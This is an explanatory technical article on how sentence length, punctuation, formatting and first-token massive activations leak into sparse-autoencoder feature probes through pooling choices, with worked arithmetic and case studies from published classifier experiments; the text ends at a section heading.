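# Sentence length and other distractor features in sparse autoencoder activations, and how to keep them out of classifiers

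## From a model's activations to a classifier's inputs

A large language model is a neural network that processes text in small pieces and predicts what comes next. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece. These numbers, called activations, carry information about the text, including its topic, grammar and tone. Researchers build probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input and predict, for instance, whether a request is harmful or whether a machine wrote an essay.

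A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features (many papers call them "latents"), nearly all of them zero at any one time. Some features respond to things a person can easily name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. This seems to make it possible to inspect what an SAE probe, a simple classifier trained on these features, relies on. Features also respond to position in a paragraph, punctuation and particular words, and some track the length of the text. If one of these properties accompanies the label in the training data, a probe can score well by relying on that property without detecting the intended concept.

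### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose someone is building a detector for requests for help with burglary, and one of the training texts is "How do I open a locked door without the key?" The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. We assume here that the ten words and the question mark are one token each, for a total of eleven. Each token has a vector of numbers, and each layer of the model adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In this kind of model, the vector at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the vector at the question mark can reflect the whole sentence.

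The SAE takes one such vector, $x$, at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder computes the activation of feature $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $W^{enc}_i$ pick out a direction among the activations, and the bias $b^{enc}_i$ sets how far $x$ must lie along it before the feature becomes active. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

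$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\; \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|_2 \;\right]$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The sum after it is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations and so encourages the SAE to represent each token with few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\|W^{dec}_i\|_2$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Other designs impose sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

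This loss has no term for meaning. Training favors features that help reconstruct the activations with few active features, and if the activations encode where a sentence began, a feature for sentence position can do that as well as a feature for burglary. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A probe that takes only features as input cannot use whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

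The detector needs one verdict on the sentence, whereas the SAE has produced eleven lists of feature activations. Pooling reduces them to one number per feature. Imagine a feature for locks and keys with an activation of 4 at "locked", 1 at "door", 3 at "key" and 0 everywhere else:

| Pooling | What it keeps for each feature | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the largest activation at any token | 4 |
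| Sum | the total over all tokens | 8 |
| Mean | the total divided by the number of tokens | 8/11, about 0.73 |
| Last token | the activation at the final token | 0 |

Studies differ in how they reduce a feature's activations across tokens to a single value. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the last token. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues), an early Anthropic study presented as preliminary, takes the maximum. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums the activations and then often binarises the result, replacing it with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. The choice can matter a great deal. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum, their SAE probes beat classifiers trained on last-token activations in 19.6%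 of comparisons, against 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token.

After pooling, the sentence is one row in a table with a column for each feature. There are usually far more columns than rows, so builders tend to discard most of the columns first. Contrastive selection keeps the $k$ features whose average pooled activation $z_i$ differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it:

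$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\mathrm{mean}(z_i \mid y=1) - \mathrm{mean}(z_i \mid y=0)\,\right|$$

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly set $k$ to 16 or 128. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) look for features that separate, for example, civil from uncivil remarks at council meetings. They first put all features on a common scale and then try values of $k$ from 16 to 256.

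Logistic regression turns the surviving features into a probability. It gives each feature a weight $w_i$, adds up the weighted activations, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(y=1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

The L1-regularised version chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid z_j) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i |w_i|$$

over the $N$ training texts. The penalty on $|w_i|$ drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list that a person can read. That list is less stable than it looks, since two features that rise and fall together can substitute for each other and the penalty may keep either one. Feldman and colleagues treat the size of a single coefficient with caution for a related reason, and rank features by their median position across many fits. A dense probe is the same kind of classifier trained on the raw activations,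 usually with an L2 penalty on squared weights, which shrinks them but seldom to zero.

A common score for either probe is the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive text above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Like the selection step and the regression, the AUC reflects differences between the two classes regardless of what causes them.

### Why builders want named features

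The units of a language model are hard to interpret individually. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, while SAE training often yields features that match one concept each. They distinguish three terms that people conflate in casual use: a feature is a number, a concept is a quality that a text may or may not have, and an interpretable feature is a number that tracks the presence of one concept. To name a feature, researchers typically show a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and others on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common.

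There is only weak evidence that a probe built from such features is also more accurate, although a handful of relevant concepts might seem easier to learn from than thousands of mixed signals. When Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from on 113 datasets, performance fell slightly under ordinary conditions and did not improve meaningfully with scarce data or unbalanced classes. Gallifant and colleagues report that SAE features outperform raw activations, but they pooled the features over the whole text and took the activations from the last token only, which puts the probe on raw activations at a disadvantage.

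The better argument for SAE probes is that they can be broken down into individual features. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) claims only that its SAE probe roughly matches dense probes with about an eighth as many inputs, and that the benefit is being able to decompose and locate the information. Someone who finds a large weight on a feature labelled "punctuation" knows where to look next. A dense probe is a single direction that may mix punctuation with burglary. However, Kantamneni and colleagues show that running a dense probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages can expose much the same problems.

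All of this depends on the features' names, which are hypotheses. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was about researchers and scientific authors. Even a good label may fit only the strongest activations. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

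### Nuisance properties and distractor features

The builder of the burglary detector might have taken the burglary requests from a chat service, where people type one line, and the innocent requests from a help desk, where they write paragraphs. Length is then a *nuisance property*, a property of the input that the classifier is not meant to use. Other examples are formatting, position and incidental vocabulary. The association between short texts and burglary is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in this dataset but need not hold elsewhere. A feature that helps predict the label in this dataset because it tracks length rather than burglary is a *distractor feature*.

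Average accuracy can hide this failure. If nine in ten texts fit the pattern, a classifier that uses only length is right 90% of the time but misses every long burglary request. The failure shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and nuisance property the classifier handles worst, and is zero in this example.

Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the task, since a feature that tracks sentence length is useful for detecting long sentences. Length was a standard target for classifiers before SAEs. Following earlier work by Adi and colleagues, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, trained classifiers to predict which of six length bins a sentence fell into from its embedding (a single vector for the whole sentence). They also listed length among the nuisance variables to control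 for in their other tests, and chose sentences so that grammatical depth would not simply track length.

"Distractor" has no settled meaning in work on SAEs, and applying it to sentence length is not established usage. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a benchmark, RAVEL, in which a "distractor attribute" is one that should stay unchanged when researchers alter another, such as a city's language when they intervene on its country. The same paper uses "spurious attribute" for something closer to a nuisance property. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), distractors are words in a prompt whose number, singular or plural, should not affect the verb. Feldman and colleagues write of "nuisance properties" and give length as an example. Here, a distractor is a feature that tracks a nuisance property in that last sense and also helps the classifier,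 since a feature that tracks length but doesn't help predict the label is harmless.

### Three faults that need different repairs

Sentence length or another distractor can reach the classifier in three ways. These look alike in a list of the classifier's weights, but a fix for one may have no effect on another.

A *dataset fault* occurs when a feature tracks length correctly and length correlates with the label in the data. Suppose the human-written reviews in a collection are two sentences long and the machine-written ones are ten. A feature that activates from the fifth sentence onwards will separate them perfectly by length alone. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features of roughly this sort, which track position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole context. One kept its pattern when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, which suggests that it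 tracks the paragraph rather than the line-break character. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares the features most active in a small reasoning model's short answers (under 1,000 tokens) and long answers (over 8,000) to mathematics problems. The decoder vectors of these features form two clusters, most clearly in the middle and late layers. This is weaker evidence because long answers presumably go with harder problems, so the clusters may partly reflect difficulty. Breaking the correlation between length and label in the data fixes a dataset fault, as does removing the feature by *ablation*, which means setting its activation to zero.

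In a *naming fault*, a feature is named after a concept but responds to a cue that accompanies it. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to the word "honestly", which the liars in some set of dialogues overuse. The builder then needs dialogues in which honest speakers say "honestly" and liars do not. Making all the dialogues equally long would not help. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) documents a candidate reasoning feature that turned out to respond to technical and geometric vocabulary. It was strongly active on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

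In a *pooling fault*, the feature is accurate at every token, but pooling makes its value depend on text length. Suppose a weapons feature has an activation of 3 at each mention of a weapon. Under sum pooling, a one-line question about building a bomb scores 3, and a museum guide that mentions ten swords scores 30. Ablating the feature would be a poor remedy because it would discard real evidence about weapons. The builder can instead change the pooling or *residualise* the feature, which means subtracting the part that length predicts.

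Comparing long texts with short ones can identify features whose values vary with length, but it doesn't always show why they vary. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the longest and shortest tenth of human-written texts in each of several domains and keeps the features whose average values differ most in every domain. A feature could make that list because it tracks each token's position or because pooling added up many small activations. Distinguishing these faults requires looking at the activations at individual tokens.

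## How sentence length enters the feature vector

Pooled SAE features can encode a text's length, even though the probe does not receive a token count. Some features track a token's position. Others are unrelated to position but have more chances to activate in a longer text, so their pooled values are larger or more often nonzero.

### Features that track position

The clearest evidence of position features comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which examines *dense* features, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. The SAEs belong to Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and each has about 16,000 features. Among the dense features of Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, the researchers found three classes that track position:

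| Class | Distance measured from | Layers where the class appears |
|---|---|---|
| Context position | the beginning of the input | throughout the model |
| Paragraph position | the last line break | mainly before layer 10 |
| Sentence position | the last full stop | mainly before layer 10 |

To find these features, the researchers ran the model on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. At every token $t$ they projected the activation vector $x_t$ onto a feature's decoder vector and compared the result with $d_t$, the distance from the relevant boundary. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces both sets of numbers with their ranks before correlating them:

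$$\rho_i = \mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{rank}(W^{dec}_i \cdot x_t),\; \mathrm{rank}(d_t)\right)$$

The coefficient $\rho_i$ is 1 if the projection always rises with distance from a boundary, −1 if it always falls, and close to 0 if there is no steady trend. A feature belonged to a class if $|\rho_i|$ exceeded 0.4. Because the threshold applies to the absolute value, the classes include features that fade after a boundary as well as those that build up. At layer 5, for example, one feature is most active at the beginnings of sentences and another at the beginnings of paragraphs.

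The threshold is fairly loose. At a correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the ranks, although the features in each class did stand apart from the rest. The sentence feature at layer 5 also responds strongly to topic sentences, so it does not track position alone. Sentence and paragraph features are hard to tell apart because line breaks often follow full stops, and the researchers assigned features that met both criteria to the sentence class.

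A more important limitation for someone building a classifier is that the test uses projections instead of feature activations. The researchers used projections because they expected the direction itself to encode position, whether or not the feature was active. But a probe receives only the activations, and in these SAEs a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. A feature that passes the test may therefore give the probe less information about position than the correlation suggests. Measuring how much less requires repeating the test on the activations.

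Training another SAE is unlikely to make dense features disappear. At layer 25, the researchers removed the part of the activations that the dense features span and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the span of an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect. This suggests that dense features reflect something in the model's activations and are not a by-product of SAE training. The evidence is less direct for sentence and paragraph features, since those appear mainly in earlier layers. Still, it is plausible that a model would represent position at every token, because predicting a full stop requires some record of the sentence's length so far.

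Sentence length can also change the feature vector when texts have the same number of tokens. For example, a feature might have an activation of 1 at the first token of each sentence and 0 elsewhere. In a 60-token text with three 20-token sentences, its sum is 3 and its mean is 0.05. In a 60-token text with six 10-token sentences, its sum is 6 and its mean is 0.10. Both the sum and the mean therefore separate texts with long sentences from texts with short ones.

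### How pooling makes other features depend on length

Now take a feature that is unrelated to both position and the concept. Suppose it is active at each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens, and always with activation $a$. In a text of $n$ tokens it is active $np$ times on average, so its expected sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sum}] = n \cdot p \cdot a$$

which triples when the text becomes three times as long. The maximum is zero only if the feature is inactive at all $n$ tokens, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore

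$$P(\text{max} > 0) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The worked numbers from here to the end of the 80/20 example below are our own arithmetic on assumed rates, not measurements. They compare texts of 20 and 60 tokens:

| Share of tokens where the feature is active | Nonzero maximum, 20 tokens | Nonzero maximum, 60 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 27 points |
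| 3% | 46% | 84% | 38 points |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | 12 points |

It is realistic for a feature in some SAEs to be active on about 1% of tokens. Gallifant and colleagues chose SAEs with about 100 active features per token, so in a dictionary of 16,384 features, the average feature is active on 0.6% of tokens.

The difference is largest for features active on a few percent of tokens, because rarer features are usually absent from both short and long texts, and more common ones appear in almost all texts. The maximum activation of a common feature can still grow with length, because activations vary in size and a longer text is more likely to contain a large one. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected maximum is 6.7 over two active tokens and 8.6 over six.

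Treating tokens as independent is a simplification, because a feature for cooking, for example, may stay active for several tokens in a row. If a feature activates in runs of five tokens but is still active on 1% of tokens overall, the chance that it activates at least once falls to roughly 4% in a 20-token text and 11% in a 60-token text. The longer text is still almost three times as likely to contain an activation.

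Averaging seems to solve the problem, since the expected mean is $p \cdot a$ at any length. This holds only if the feature behaves in the same way at every token. If its expected activation at position $t$ is $g(t)$, the expected mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mean}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(t)$$

which changes with $n$ unless $g$ is flat. A feature that becomes active only late in a text has a higher mean in longer texts. One that is active only at the first token contributes $g(1)/n$, because that token makes up 1/20 of a short text and 1/60 of a long one.

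Like the maximum, the mean is zero exactly when the feature is inactive on every token, so a 1% feature has a nonzero mean in 18% of the short texts and 45% of the long ones. A later step that depends only on whether a value is nonzero, such as binarising or some kinds of feature selection, will bring back the length dependence that averaging appeared to remove.

Last-token pooling avoids accumulation, because our 1% feature has a 1% chance of being active at the final token at any text length. But the position of the final token is the length of the text, so a context-position feature can reveal the length directly. The following table compares the methods for four imaginary features, with values for a 20-token text before the arrow and a 60-token text after it.

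| Feature | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of 3 at tokens 1 to 10 | 3 → 3 | 30 → 30 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Activation of 3 from token 31 onwards | 0 → 3 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 3 |
| Activation of 60 at the first token only | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Activation of 3 at a random 1% of tokens (expected value) | 0.55 → 1.36 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

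No method keeps all four features constant as sentence length changes. The late feature varies with length under every method, while the features active at the start vary only under the mean.

There is good evidence that activations at a single token contain its position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses linear regressions on raw activations from the middle layers of eight models to predict the logarithm of token position. On held-out articles, with each paragraph cut off at 128 tokens, the regressions explained 91% to 99% of the variance. These were dense regressions, so an SAE that reconstructs the activations incompletely may retain less information about position. Still, the activations at the last token, which a last-token probe takes as input, contain detailed information about length.

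The final token has other nuisance properties too. It may be a question mark in one class and a full stop in the other. If the builder truncates long texts at a fixed limit, they tend to end mid-sentence while short texts end with punctuation, so a punctuation feature separates them by length.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found many features for punctuation and other non-semantic properties among the most active at the final token. The study is about steering (adding a feature's decoder vector to a model's activations to change its output), but its method of choosing features resembles contrastive selection. Xie compared prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lower case, and listed the most active features at the last token of each. In the lower-case test, three of the top five features were the same with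 and without the instruction. The automatic labels of the other two concerned audio and punctuation, yet steering with either one made over 90% of the answers comply with the instruction. So the top features at the last token may be a poor guide to what distinguishes two sets of texts, and their labels may not show which features do distinguish them.

### From length to the label

Length dependence misleads a classifier when length and label go together. Suppose that 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative texts are long, at 60 tokens, and that the rest are 20 tokens. After max pooling, the 1% feature from above is active in

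$$0.8 \times 45.3\% + 0.2 \times 18.2\% \approx 40\%$$

of the positives and

$$0.2 \times 45.3\% + 0.8 \times 18.2\% \approx 24\%$$

of the negatives. The feature has no connection with the concept, but contrastive selection would find a gap of 16 percentage points. If 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives are long in the next dataset, the gap reverses, to 24% and 40%. If both classes contain the same share of long texts, it vanishes.

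This feature alone is a weak classifier, with an AUC of 0.58, but a probe can combine many such features. Suppose a probe uses 16 independent ones and labels a text positive when at least five are active. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this rule is right 73% of the time on the original data and 27% of the time after the reversal. Adding more features brings accuracy on the original data closer to 80%, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the exact length.

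Sum pooling can make the problem worse, particularly for dense features. A feature active on 30% of tokens is active about 6 times in a short text and 18 times in a long one, with typical deviations of only 2 and 3.5, so its sum is almost a direct measure of length. In the 80/20 dataset, the average positive has 52 tokens and the average negative 28. If the dense feature has an activation of 2 whenever it is active, its average sum differs between the classes by $24 \times 0.3 \times 2 = 14.4$. Suppose a concept feature is active once in every positive, with an activation of 5, and never in a negative. Its average sum differs by only 5, so contrastive selection on the raw sums would rank the dense feature first, even though the concept feature separates the classes perfectly. Putting the features on a common scale first corrects the ranking in this example, but the dense feature's sum still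 depends on length. Removing that dependence would require changing the data or the pooling, or residualising the feature.

### What comparisons of pooling methods found

Gallifant and colleagues compared several versions of sum pooling on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. One version summed all activations. Others kept only the 20 or 50 largest activations at each token before summing. They tried each version with and without binarising the result, and trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

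The binarised sum of all activations beat both the last-token dense probe and a classifier based on word frequencies. Keeping only the top activations at each token sometimes worked slightly better, especially with 50 features and without binarising, but it required more computation, so Gallifant and colleagues made the binarised full sum their default. They did not compare the sum with the mean or maximum across tokens.

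None of these versions removes the effect of length. Keeping the top 50 features at each token limits how much one token contributes, but a text with three times as many tokens can still contribute three times as much. Binarising limits the final value, but a longer text still has more chances to reach the threshold. If a feature's activation is above 1 whenever it is active, one active token is enough to reach a threshold of 1, so the probabilities are the same as for a nonzero maximum, 18% and 45% in our example.

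Weaker features can be even more sensitive to length. If the 1% feature has an activation of 0.6, its sum exceeds 1 only when it is active at two or more tokens. By our calculation, this happens in 1.7% of the 20-token texts and 12% of the 60-token texts. The longer texts are therefore about seven times as likely to receive a 1, up from two and a half times before.

Gallifant and colleagues' evaluation cannot separate better detection from length leakage. They used five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of a dataset and tests on the remaining fifth. Any imbalance in length would be present in both parts, so a pooling method could score higher by picking it up. This does not show that their classifiers relied on length. They list testing on new domains as a next step, in part to check whether the features' success depends on correlations specific to one domain.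 The advantage that Kantamneni and colleagues found for max pooling could have the same explanation, because the maximum provides both more evidence about the concept and more information about length.

Using a feature's maximum activation makes sense because builders usually care about the strongest sign of a property in a text, not its average presence. A single request for bomb-making instructions matters however much harmless text surrounds it, but mean pooling would dilute its signal. The maximum also has the advantage of ignoring repetition, but it still depends on how many tokens could have activated the feature.

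*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) represents each document by the maximum activation of each feature across its tokens. It binarises these values to record whether the document contains each concept, then looks for features that appear in a larger share of one dataset than another. If documents had 60 tokens in one dataset and 20 in the other, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens and is irrelevant to both datasets would show a difference of 27 percentage points.

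In one application, Jiang and colleagues compared answers from Grok-4 with answers from nine other models, and reported that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. They had a language model check each answer for clarifications, which protects against a misleading feature label. Length could still explain part of the difference, since a longer answer has more room for a clarification. The raw difference is the right measure of how often users will encounter clarifications, but a classifier meant to detect a particular style should not favour long answers. Jiang and colleagues list the method of aggregating features among the choices that need better benchmarking.

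### Massive activations and the first token

Mean pooling is especially sensitive to unusual activations at the first token, which many language models produce. *Massive activations* are extremely large values in a few components of the activation vector, at a small number of tokens. Early layers produce them, often at the first token and largely regardless of the text's content. They accompany *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention.

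These values are so large that they dominate the variation in the activations. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the first token is not always the only source.

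An SAE also has to reconstruct this signal. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but does not penalize the size of their activations, so it can rebuild PC1 from many different combinations of features. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features that the SAE was allowed to use on tokens with massive activations were partly aligned with PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that jointly rebuild PC1 are active almost exclusively at the first token. Under mean pooling, the value of such a feature shrinks as the text gets longer, as in the third row of the table above, even though its activation at the first token may barely change from text to text. Sum and max pooling would leave the value roughly constant.

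The researchers are mainly concerned that these features make SAEs look both better and less reproducible than they are. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage to the model's predictions had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A builder who selects features by their importance to the model could therefore end up with a set specific to one training run. SAEs with an L1 penalty did not show this problem, since penalising the size of activations favours features that point along PC1.

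The proposed remedy is a *bypass*, which handles PC1 separately from the SAE. It first finds the unit vector $v_1$ that points along PC1, using activations from which it has subtracted the average $\mu$. It then removes that component from every activation vector,

$$x_\perp = (x-\mu) - \left(v_1 \cdot (x-\mu)\right) v_1$$

and trains the SAE to reconstruct $x_\perp$. Before the reconstruction goes back into the language model, the bypass adds the average and the PC1 component back in, because the model needs them. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recur across training runs rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The error in reconstructing everything outside PC1 also fell, by up to 34%.

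These improvements barely changed the accuracy of SAE probes. The researchers tested the probes on four tasks, two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. For each task, they drew up to 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts per class, selected features by the mutual information between the class and whether a feature was active, and trained logistic regressions. Mean pooling covered the first 64 tokens, while last-token pooling used texts of up to 128 tokens. The table gives percent accuracy with 20 features, averaged over the four tasks and over five SAEs of each kind per model.

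| Model | Mean, standard SAE | Mean, bypass SAE | Last token, standard SAE | Last token, bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.14 | 74.82 | 63.49 | 63.75 |
| Pythia-160M | 73.66 | 74.16 | 55.92 | 61.78 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.75 | 79.70 | 65.11 | 64.84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.01 | 79.33 | 66.38 | 66.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.44 | 79.27 | 71.18 | 70.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.92 | 79.30 | 67.72 | 69.90 |
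| Gemma-2-2B | 80.52 | 80.78 | 71.50 | 71.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.81 | 80.07 | 69.11 | 68.82 |

With mean pooling, the average effect of the bypass was less than one percentage point for every model. On individual tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.44 points to a gain of 3.13. With last-token pooling, only Pythia-160M and Qwen-2.5-7B gained more than a point.

The choice of pooling mattered far more. With standard SAEs, mean pooling beat last-token pooling by 8 to 18 points. The most likely reason is that the mean uses evidence from many tokens, although the two methods also had different limits on text length. The experiment did not control for length or test on data where the relation between length and label changed, so it cannot show how much of the advantage, if any, came from length.

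Massive activations do not appear to have been an important shortcut on these tasks. A classifier that used only the average PC1 value reached 38% to 40% accuracy, lower than a classifier that used 20 randomly chosen SAE features. Dense probes reached 79% to 86%, and removing PC1 from their inputs changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The average PC1 value could be more useful on a dataset where length strongly predicts the label, because the first token's share of the average depends on length.

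Removing PC1 leaves much of the information about position in the activations. When the researchers repeated their position regressions on raw activations without PC1, the regressions still explained between 68% and 95% of the variance in the logarithm of token position. PC1 alone explained only 17% to 26%. A bypass SAE, which trains on activations without PC1, can therefore still learn position features.

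## Classifiers that learned the wrong thing

In the best-documented cases, from 2024 and early 2025, SAE probes used formatting instructions, final full stops and question marks as shortcuts. Nobody traced these failures to sentence length, but a feature that tracks length can enter a classifier in the same way and pass the same tests.

### Academic formatting in a bioweapons classifier

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary experiments on classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several synthetic sets and one set labelled "human".

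The researchers then looked at the prompts that activated the most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed predictions towards "harmless", responded to instructions for formatting an academic publication. Such instructions are poor evidence that a request is safe, but in three of the synthetic sets the feature was active on 10–15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The training data came from the same distribution as one of these sets, so the feature was useful for predicting the training labels. The fault was in the dataset, because the feature did track academic formatting, which was associated with harmlessness in the data.

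Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all but two of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human set. The evaluation data shared the training data's correlation between the feature and the labels, so the drop may not mean that the feature helped the classifier recognise dangerous requests. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the feature is active on 120 of them, 100 of which are harmless. If the classifier has no other evidence about those 120 prompts, it gets 100 right with the feature, by calling them all harmless, but only about 60 without it, by guessing. Ablation would then lose about 40 correct answers, or four percentage points, even though the classifier is no worse at recognising dangerous requests.

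Ablation would not hurt performance if the 120 prompts were evenly split between the classes, or if the feature were almost never active. The result on the human set is consistent with either. Ablation also brought no measurable improvement there, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the classifier used a shortcut than that ablation fixes it. Text that strongly activated the feature also misled the dense probe, so the problem was not specific to SAEs.

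With max pooling, the SAE probe beat the dense probe on every synthetic set, but last-token pooling worked better on the human set. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why. They suggested that max pooling might overfit because it supplies about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and that spurious correlations in the synthetic data might contribute. If prompt length differed between the classes, max pooling would have exposed that difference too.

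The study's most encouraging result has a similar weakness. On a synthetic set made by translating another into several languages and encodings, the SAE probe reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the dense probe. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that SAE probes may generalise better to unfamiliar formats. But translating a prompt preserves its request for academic formatting, and the formatting feature was active on 10–15% of the translated set as well. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the SAE probe was detecting dangerous requests across languages or only the formatting shortcut.

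### A full stop at the end of the text

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found a simpler shortcut in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. A single feature, taken at the last token, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

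The researchers made the same discovery with a dense probe, which scored punctuation tokens highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. An SAE may still be more useful when there are several shortcuts, because a strong cue could hide a weaker one in a dense probe's single ranking of tokens. Public SAEs also often come with feature labels, which a builder can read first.

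These datasets contained other suspicious cues besides full stops. In a test of whether headlines dated from the Obama administration, the best single feature reached an AUC of 0.782, although its label described strings of numbers with mathematical notation. The label may be wrong, as it was for the feature that identified Italian places, but either way it gives no reason to trust the classifier on headlines from another source.

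A mismatch between a feature and the labels can also mean that the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. The feature had an AUC of 0.76, and many of its apparent errors were sentences that were marked as acceptable but looked ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

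On sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature beat an SAE probe with 128 features, which beat the dense probe by a considerable margin. The vote is an imperfect standard, since an earlier check by native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels. Still, a builder who discarded the feature because it disagreed with the labels would have lost the best of the three at finding labelling errors. Here too, reading the dense probe's errors led to the same mislabelled sentences.

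Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why they could not reproduce Anthropic's advantage for SAE probes. Anthropic had used one dataset, which was not available to them, and had compared max-pooled features with max-pooled raw activations. The latter is a weak baseline, because the individual components of an activation vector are unlikely to have a meaning that makes their maximum informative. A stronger baseline lets the probe learn which tokens matter:

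$$s(X)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_{u=1}^{n}e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines the token's weight $a_t$, and $v$ determines how strongly the token counts for or against the concept. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average over the text. When the researchers added this probe to the comparison and chose between pooled and last-token versions for each side, SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets, down from 19.6%. Much of the apparent benefit of max-pooled features therefore came from comparing them with a classifier that used only one token.

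### Whether sparse probes resist shortcuts

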